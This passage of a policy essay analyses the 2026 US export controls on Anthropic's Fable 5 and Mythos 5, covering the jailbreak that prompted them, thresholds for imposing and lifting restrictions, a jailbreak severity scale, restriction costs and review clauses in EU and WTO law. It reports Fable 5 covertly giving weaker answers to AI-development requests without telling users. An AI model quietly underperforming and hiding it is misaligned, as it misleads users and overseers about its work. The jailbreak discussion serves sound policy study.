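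Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the controls without being the only reason for them.

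A developer's conduct affects risk, because a company that dismisses warnings will take longer to fix the next vulnerability. But the administration never said what response would have been good enough, and a developer can't aim for a standard that depends on whether officials feel taken seriously.

#### The objections from security experts and lawyers

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. If defenders were using these models to repair software, withdrawing them made attacks with other tools more likely to succeed, and an estimate of the risk from Fable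 5 alone would not include that effect.

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to act as it did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

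The main difficulty is that people who use a model through Anthropic's servers never receive the model. The department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked this authority in June. The military-intelligence rule also covers only particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

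The second legal ground depends on the risk being "unacceptable", which is a single threshold. That ground seems to disappear once the risk falls even slightly below that threshold. A department that wanted to keep the controls until the risk fell further would probably need a different legal basis.

### What had changed by 30 June

The conditions for lifting the controls kept changing. On the first day, an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The same day, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Later, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

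| Condition | When officials named it | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The government strengthens its own security | 12 June | H, the harm from an attack, or the attacker's chance of success |
| Anthropic fixes the jailbreak | 12 June | f, the chance that safeguards fail |
| Nobody can bypass the guardrails | Mid-June | f, which would have to be zero |
| Safeguards are appropriate for listed partners | 26 June | N, the number of attempts |
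| The present risk of diversion is acceptable | 30 June | Not specified |

No developer could have met the third condition, because experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Taken literally, the condition sets L at zero and makes the restriction permanent. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked the department to state by 26 June the specific criteria it would use to rescind the licence requirement (US House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

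#### The new classifier

The clearest change to the models was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and these go to the weaker Opus 4.8. These mistakes are hard to avoid when the jailbreak looks like a programmer's request for help with bugs.

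The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon found, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that technique would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that opening Fable 5 to the public carried a risk of 12 deaths a year on 12 June, and that half of this risk came from the reported technique. Blocking the technique almost completely would reduce the risk to about 6. That is below the imposing threshold (U) of 10 but above the lifting threshold (L) of 4, so a rule with two thresholds would have kept the model offline.

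If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it barely changed the risk. In that case, a fixed rule could justify both imposing the controls on 12 June and lifting them on 30 June only if officials had decided in between that their first estimate of the risk was too high.

The government's testers may have reached that conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter a company that its own department had just restricted, but the description comes from Anthropic, without test results. If it also applies to the old safeguards, the original case for withdrawing Fable 5 looks weaker. That wouldn't prove the government was wrong, because strong safeguards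 can still have one serious flaw.

#### Anthropic's commitments and the power to re-impose

According to the German broadcaster DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick's letter of 30 June linked the lifting of the controls to three commitments. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity.

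Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary industry standard.

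Most of these promises are about later models. Quick reporting could reduce the risk from Fable 5 by shortening the time a new hole stays open, but joint research would have done very little to make it safer by 1 July. The promises seem to have been mainly an answer to the complaint about Anthropic's conduct.

Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Under the first condition, a late report to the government could be grounds for reimposing them even if the risk had not risen, and the second condition could cover almost any change.

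### Why the model with fewer safeguards came back first

The jailbreak was a way around Fable 5's classifiers. The safety of Mythos 5 had always depended much more on who was using the model than on classifiers, so it made sense that Mythos 5 returned while Fable 5 stayed offline.

In the invented example, releasing a model to the public with classifiers causes 3 deaths a year. Releasing it without classifiers, but only to vetted users, causes 40 × 0.02, or 0.8, deaths a year if the vetting stops 98% of attackers. With good vetting, a restricted release without classifiers can therefore be safer than a public release with them.

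The approval of 26 June also matched the risk in the first letter. Limiting access to a list of known American institutions directly addresses the fear that a foreign intelligence service will get the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 names, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so their use of the model could also reduce the harm from attacks. The approval exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so the department was now judging people by employer rather than nationality.

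Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick could change the list at any time, which made the step easy to reverse. But the step can't have produced much evidence for the next one, because the controls on Fable 5 ended only four days later. The government must have relied on the tests of the new classifier and on its talks with Anthropic.

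Some earlier users of Mythos 5 still lacked access after the licence requirement ended. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic was restoring the model only to government-approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials about its other partners. Because an informal restriction remained after the legal one ended, anyone judging whether a restriction is over should check who can actually use the model.

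### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about how severe one jailbreak was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria, which correspond roughly to links in the chain.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
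| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster | Δp |
| Breadth | Helps with a narrow set of targets | Works for many kinds of attack | Δp, across more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | f |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online | f, for more attackers |

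The two sides would probably have agreed that Amazon's technique was easy to use. They would have disagreed about capability gain and breadth. Anthropic rated both close to nothing, while officials rated them as equal to the full abilities of Mythos 5. With a published scale, both sides would have known which tests to run before anyone withdrew a model, though the scale would not have settled the disagreement.

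A regulator turning the scale into a threshold should require a minimum capability gain before the other scores count, because adding up the scores can rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. Suppose that each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A well-known jailbreak that works every time on many tasks but gives attackers nothing new scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, or 9 in total. A far more dangerous jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is harder to find and use might score 3, 2, 2 and 1, or 8 in total. The rule could, for example, restrict a model's cyber functions when an unrepaired jailbreak scores at least 2 on both capability gain and breadth.

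The scale is less useful for setting L because it rates a single known jailbreak, while the risk of lifting a restriction also depends on jailbreaks that nobody has reported. A lifting threshold could therefore require that the known jailbreak be repaired and that independent attackers, searching for a period set in advance, find nothing that scores above 1.

A jailbreak's score can also fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it became public would have scored high for capability gain, but would score nothing now that ordinary scanners can detect it. This makes sense for judging one jailbreak, but over several years each new model could make the next one's jailbreaks look harmless unless the scale has a fixed baseline.

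The scale would rate models made by some of the companies drafting it, so the government should set the thresholds and check the scores. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the thresholds in 0Y521, its holding category for newly controlled items, by listing the technical parameters that make a model a concern.

The scores are also useful only if people report jailbreaks to those who rate them. Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay them and the programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

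### A different condition rather than a lower threshold

Later testimony explained the process behind the order but not the standard. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI does such assessments and that this kind of letter needed no review by other departments. On 3 August five US senators were still asking what the criteria were for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting" restrictions, and how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk (US Senate, 2026).

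The controls were certainly easier to impose than to lift in two of the three senses distinguished at the start. The government imposed them about a day after Jassy's call and took eighteen days to remove them. It also imposed them on the basis of one report, but lifted them only after a repair, new tests and a set of promises.

There is no sign that the risk itself had to fall below a lower level before the controls were lifted. In his 30 June statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models but doesn't say how large they were or could have been.

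With the safeguards it had on 30 June, Fable 5 would probably have escaped the controls on 12 June. The demand that day was to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the source familiar with the government's thinking said that a fix or a pause would have been enough. If so, the controls ended at a level of risk no lower than the level that would have avoided them. By the end, Anthropic also had to add cooperation on future models. Getting the restriction lifted therefore required more of Anthropic than avoiding it would have, but most of what was added did not make Fable 5 safer.

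The department does not appear to have re-imposed the controls, although Anthropic loosened the public model's safeguards in September to let it look for software vulnerabilities. That is most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. The government may have decided that this was never very dangerous, or that defences had improved enough to allow it. Without a published threshold, another developer can't tell which, or whether the same behaviour would get its own model withdrawn.

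## Counting the cost of keeping a restriction

The June controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as attackers. This kind of loss isn't part of the risk if lifted, but it raises the break-even point, the level of risk at which a restriction does as much harm as good. In the earlier example, this point was seven deaths a year, with L at 4 and U at 10. If the restriction turned out to harm society as much as twelve deaths a year would, both thresholds should rise by five, to 9 and 15. The regulator should then lift the restriction on a model with a risk of 8, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

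### Who pays

| Who pays | What they lose | How to measure it | What can distort the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Answers to harmless requests | Review a sample of blocked requests and estimate the time lost on the harmless ones | People who give up asking leave no blocked requests |
| Defenders | Flaws they would have repaired | Serious flaws repaired with the restricted model, minus those repaired with the best model still open to them | Counting flaws found instead of flaws repaired |
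| Researchers | Experiments delayed or abandoned | Give researchers the same tasks with and without the model | An average over all users hides a large loss to a few |
| Excluded countries | Protection for their own systems | Compare repair times and break-ins at similar organisations with and without access | Organisations with access may have been better protected already |
| The developer | Sales and staff time | Compare revenue with a forecast made before the restriction | The developer writes the forecast |
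| The public | Safety, if less careful developers gain ground | Track those developers' market share and how many months they are behind | Both can change for other reasons |

In an earlier example, a classifier blocked 100,000 biology requests, of which 99 were harmful. If each harmless request that was blocked delayed someone by three minutes, users lost about 5,000 hours, nearly three years of one person's work. Most users would barely notice, since a system like Fable 5's passes the blocked question to a weaker model, but a vaccine researcher might lose a whole project.

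Fable 5 also had a restriction that made it deliberately give weaker answers to users who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. If such requests make up 0.1% of traffic, the restriction weakens the answers to three in ten of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction appalling. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that it would also hold back people who build AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

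Anthropic apologised within a day and made the restriction visible, while warning that users might see more false positives. The losses from a hidden restriction are almost impossible to measure, because a researcher who gets a poor answer may blame her question or the model. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised the separate objection that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. A developer can therefore gain from a restriction on everyone else, and a regulator should subtract that gain from the losses the developer reports.

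Lost sales can overstate a restriction's harm to society. If a customer moves to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the developer loses the whole contract, but society loses only the difference in quality and the trouble of switching. Because honest customers don't use models to attack people, their switching reduces safety only if the rival uses the money to build dangerous models sooner or with weaker safeguards.

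### What defenders gained from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a model that the public could not use, so its results are the best evidence of what other defenders went without. In the first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher.

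While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to the comparison in the table, because one team used both models on nearly the same product. It suggests that a browser maker without access to Mythos Preview would have missed about nine in ten of these flaws, which would have remained a danger. However, Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

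Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, improved much more slowly. The May count of repairs in the next table is from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later counts are from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use.

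| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Recorded repairs fell from about seven a week before September to two a week afterwards. The real number is probably higher, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without a public notice and updates its records only occasionally. But there are too few people to do the work. A serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, and Anthropic says that some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly. Others have to deal with wrong or trivial reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six more as minor.

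The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its figures.

Where maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, giving more people the model mainly lengthens the queue, so restricting it does defenders little harm. Companies that repair their own code lose more, but they can use publicly available models instead. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws with one such model, Opus 4.7.

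The regulator also needs to know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have used. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found attacks on two of them. At that rate, 1,000 extra repairs would fix four or five flaws that attackers would have used. This estimate may be too low, since prompt repairs could be why attackers left the other 440 alone. Even a single flaw in popular software can expose thousands of organisations.

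#### Countries without access

Even after its June expansion, Project Glasswing left out most countries. Government agencies in those countries benefit when a partner repairs widely used software, but they get no help with software they wrote themselves. A repair can also put them in more danger for a while, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

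The Glasswing figures cover what partners found, so they don't measure what agencies outside the project missed. Agencies that never applied are as hard to count as the patients who never got clozapine. A regulator could make a rough estimate by asking a developer to scan a sample of excluded agencies' systems and recording how many serious flaws the agencies' own tools had missed.

A developer can also reduce the harm from keeping a restriction by searching for flaws on other people's behalf. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes a $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that produced patches for 948 potential flaws. A foreign government could easily afford that price, about $1,270 per flaw, if the developer agreed to do the work. OpenAI says it now does such searches free for open-source software.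 However, agencies may hesitate to hand over their own code. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that independent checks of the model's results are limited so far.

### Why the benefit shrinks

A restriction prevents only the harm that attackers could not have done with other tools. As other developers catch up, the restriction prevents less harm, even if the restricted model is as dangerous as ever. Models with published weights (open-weight models) matter most because nobody can withdraw them. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

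Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the institute's range applies to it, open models with similar cyber skills should have appeared between early August and early November. Some evidence from the autumn fits this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI models' cyber risks began to materialise. But defenders disclose flaws too, and the disclosures don't show which models anyone used. More direct evidence comes from The Vanguard USA, which relays security researchers' complaints that OpenAI's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed.

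In Anthropic's records, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck thinks this happened because the longer a finding waits for repair, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. Part of the rise may be due to a late update of the records. Even so, other people found those flaws without Anthropic's help, and some of them may have used ordinary tools.

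An average lag is only a rough guide to any one danger. Open models could be four months behind the leading models in general and a year behind in designing pathogens, or they could already match them in the one skill an attacker needs.

### When a restriction stops paying

Suppose that a restriction prevents 10 units of harm a month at first, that this benefit halves every two months as other models catch up, and that the restriction costs 2 units a month throughout. After t months, the monthly benefit is

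10 × 2^(−t/2)

This equals the cost when 2^(t/2) = 5, so t = 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.6 months.

| Restriction kept for | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14.4 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 4.6 months | 23.1 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| 8 months | 27.1 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| 12 months | 28.4 | 24.0 | 4.4 |
| 16 months | 28.7 | 32.0 | −3.3 |

Since the fifth month, the restriction has done more harm than good each month, and by the end of the year the monthly harm exceeds the monthly benefit by nearly 2 units. A regulator who reviewed the whole record would still approve of the restriction, because its total benefit over the year is greater than its total harm. The regulator should instead compare next month's benefit with next month's harm and ignore the total so far.

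Halving the cost extends the restriction's useful life by one halving period (two months), to 6.6 months. If the benefit halves every four months instead of every two, the useful life doubles to 9.3 months. Misjudging how fast rivals catch up therefore matters more here than misjudging the cost by the same proportion.

The benefit might instead stay at 10 units a month until one rival publishes an equally capable model, then drop close to 0. If there is a 29% chance of that happening each month, the average benefit follows the same smooth curve. But if no such model has appeared after 4.6 months, the restriction is still preventing 10 units a month and should stay. A fixed end date makes sense only if the benefit declines gradually or the regulator can't tell what rivals have released.

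#### If defenders use the time for repairs

Repairs can shorten or lengthen the restriction. If defenders would make the same repairs with or without it, and those repairs remove a tenth of the remaining danger each month, the benefit of the restriction falls faster, and the restriction is no longer worth keeping after about 3.6 months.

A restriction is worth keeping for longer if defenders have the model and attackers don't, because each extra month lets defenders repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Suppose each month's repairs prevent 1 unit of harm that would have followed the model's release. This offsets half the monthly loss from the restriction, so the restriction is worth keeping for 6.6 months. If the repairs prevent 2 units or more, it is worth keeping for as long as they continue at that rate.

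The second case is the usual argument for letting defenders go first, and it holds only while they are making repairs. Mozilla was making them, but the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned recorded just 15 repairs in eight more weeks, so a regulator who extended a restriction to give those projects more time would have gained very little.

#### If one disaster dominates

Now suppose that 3 of the 10 units of benefit come from a small chance of an attack with an engineered pathogen, and no other model is close to the restricted one in this field. The other 7 units halve every two months as before. Until another model catches up, the benefit can't fall below 3. The cost is only 2, so the restriction should stay.

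The regulator can do better by splitting the restriction. If blocking the pathogen questions accounts for only 0.5 of the monthly cost, she should keep that block and lift the rest after about 4.4 months.

Those 3 units might represent a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of an attack that does 300,000 units of harm. Nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately. If the true chance is a tenth of that, even the narrow filter costs more than it saves. If it is ten times higher, the filter is worth sixty times its cost. People will see the cost every month but almost certainly never see the benefit, so over time they will tend to undervalue the filter, whichever estimate is right.

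### When a rival has moved first

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and attackers can use either one. Each month, restricting both would prevent 10 units of harm and cost 2 units per model. If only one developer restricts its model, attackers switch to the other, and the restriction prevents perhaps 1 unit. Each developer can then truthfully say that its restriction costs more than it prevents. If both lift their restrictions for that reason, the public is 6 units a month worse off than if both had kept them.

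Developers' policies have from the beginning let them loosen restrictions in response to rivals. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have had to press the US government to act. OpenAI's similar clause adds the condition that overall risk must not increase.

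Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause. Earlier versions had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't provide them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that if one company pauses and the others don't, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

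In its announcement, Anthropic also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results don't persuade them. The political climate had also turned against regulation.

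Some safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community.

GovAI also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under any rule with a threshold for imposing restrictions, a very heavy restriction can weaken the evidence for imposing it in this way.

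None of these reasons is that the models had become less dangerous. In February, Anthropic changed what it had promised to do about later models, but it did not lift any existing safeguard. Under the old policy it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

#### The critics

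In a GovAI commentary, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first viewed the change to Anthropic's policy rather negatively. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also thought a pause would have been a more credible warning than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. They feared that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's as the excuse. They also argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

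Their final view was more favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought it was better for the company to admit this than to leave a promise to pause in place and later get out of it by arguing that its own models added little risk.

That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't help the public in the example, who still lose 6 units a month. A promise to restrict if the other developer does too would help, and Anthropic has made a version of it. It will match or exceed its competitors' protections, and delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show this. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't commit to one.

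### Lower risk or more expensive restraint

A rival's progress can have two effects, which developers often describe as a single reason to relax a restriction. It can reduce marginal risk, so that lifting the restriction would do less extra harm than before. It can also make keeping the restriction more damaging to the developer, which loses customers and its lead.

| What a rival does | Extra harm from lifting | Cost of restraint |
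|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of an equally capable model | Falls | Rises |
| Sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards | Falls, while that model stays on sale | Rises |
| Offers such a model only to vetted customers | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Has nearly finished training such a model | Does not change yet | Rises |
| Wins customers with a coding model that is no use to attackers | Does not change | Rises |

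The developer feels the same pressure in all five cases, but the model's marginal risk has fallen only in the first two. In the fourth case, Anthropic could already lose the significant lead that its promise to delay depends on.

Version 3.4 of the policy has some protection against confusing the two effects. It uses "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the unavoidable risks from other companies' systems. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. The policy commits Anthropic to acknowledging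 a significant risk from its models even where their share of the industry's total is small.

These disclosures are useful, but they leave open how much risk a company may justify by pointing to a rival's model. The policy uses its fixed 2023 baseline only to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for novel weapons. A company can then use marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead by comparing its model with what competitors offer today, which brings back the circular reasoning that the fixed baseline prevents. If three companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one changes almost nothing, so each company can report a marginal risk near zero while the three models together cause 10 units of harm a month.

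A regulator can avoid this by counting as alternatives only models she cannot restrict, such as those with published weights or sold from abroad. She should judge the other models together, as if one company owned them all. In the example with two developers, she would then compare 10 units of harm with 4 units of cost and restrict both.

She may still decide that the cost of keeping the restriction has become too high. In that case she should publish the new cost estimate and raise the thresholds openly, as in the example where the break-even point moved from seven deaths a year to twelve. If she lowers the risk estimate instead, she will start from a false figure the next time she decides whether to restrict the model.

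## Writing the review clause: who decides, by when, and how restrictions return

A new estimate of risk or cost can lead to a restriction being lifted only if someone is required to review the estimate and decide. A review clause names that person and sets the date. Its drafter has to choose who may impose a restriction, who may lift it, when the first review takes place, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive then. The drafter should also decide whether part of a restriction can end before the rest, what would bring a lifted restriction back, and what the public gets to read. Existing laws offer wording for most of these choices, and some of it is worth copying.

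### Two tests for the EU's high-risk list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including emotion recognition and remote biometric identification. Listing a use imposes duties such as testing and risk management but doesn't ban it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current tests for changing the list. Under Article 7, the European Commission may add a use in an area the list already covers if its risk is "equivalent to, or greater than, the risk of harm" from the uses already there. It may remove a use that "no longer poses any significant risks to fundamental rights, health or safety" if removing it "does not decrease the overall level of protection" under EU law.

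This rule has two thresholds. Suppose that risks below 2 are insignificant and that every listed use scored at least 6 when it was added. A listed use whose risk has fallen from 7 to 4 stays on the list, even though a new use that scores 4 would not be added.

Article 7 has three flaws that a drafter copying it should fix. It doesn't specify whether the Commission should compare a new use with the least risky listed use or with a typical one. The second condition for removal is also ambiguous. If no other EU law covers a use, taking it off the list always removes some protection, so a strict reading could rule out every such removal. Finally, the Commission "is empowered" to remove a use but never has to, so a harmless use can stay listed indefinitely.

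Article 6 makes the last asymmetry explicit. It exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Adding and deleting exemptions both require "concrete and reliable evidence", but the Commission "is empowered" to add them and "shall" delete them, so only tightening is mandatory.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both tests in Article 7 unchanged. The duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, so the removal test has no track record yet. A change to the list takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. Because either can block additions as well as removals, the procedure favours keeping the list as it is. Three months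 may be acceptable for a whole category of uses, but it is far too long to wait before restricting a dangerous model.

### Asking for a second look at a model

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text with the 2026 amendments, the provider can request reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

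The criteria for designating a model and for reassessing it are the same, so the risk threshold is the same for both, but a different party has to act. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. To have the designation reassessed, the provider must present new reasons, and the Commission "may decide to reassess" but doesn't have to.

The six months are the minimum time a provider must wait before requesting a reassessment, and they don't set a deadline for the Commission's decision. In the previous section's example, a restriction stopped being worthwhile after 4.6 months, before a provider under Article 52 could have made that request. The wait does less harm in the EU because a designated model can stay on the market.

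The words "arisen since" clearly cover a new safeguard, but they may not cover a claim that the first estimate was too high, because the model itself has not become less dangerous. A drafter should add that a better measurement of an old fact counts as a new reason.

Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The 2026 amendments contain a better template in a different procedure. If a national authority suspects certain AI companies of breaking the Act, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, to step in. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act.

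### Provisional measures and the 30-day window

International trade law has a rule for imposing restrictions before there is enough evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers import restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. Countries must normally base these restrictions on a risk assessment. But Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a provisional measure based on "available pertinent information" where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The country must then "seek to obtain the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

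Article 5.7 gives the duty to investigate to whoever imposed the restriction, which neither of the EU procedures does. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this duty against Japan, which had required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of apples, cherries and other crops. Japan had neither looked for the missing information nor reviewed the measure in time, although the duty dated only from 1995. In a later case, also about Japanese rules on apples, the Appellate Body held that the exception applies when there is too little evidence, not whenever scientists remain uncertain. An AI regulator under a similar rule couldn't keep a restriction indefinitely just because some doubt remained. But it took a trade dispute to settle what a "reasonable" time for review meant in Japan's case, and a drafter can avoid that by setting a numerical deadline.

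Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the models to "other trusted partners". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes this as 30 days before public release, which would be a later date in a staged release.

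The window closes after 30 days whatever the tests find, so the developer never has to show that the model is safe. The order sets a threshold for designating a model, but no threshold for removing the designation and no date for reviewing it. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This didn't contradict the order, which left the departments' other legal powers intact. A drafter who wants a restriction to end on a fixed date should therefore bar officials from extending it under another law on the same evidence.

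### Who imposes and who lifts

One official should be able to impose a restriction quickly, because a committee may need weeks. A restriction based only on suspicion should then expire after, say, 14 days unless the agency has found that the risk is above U.

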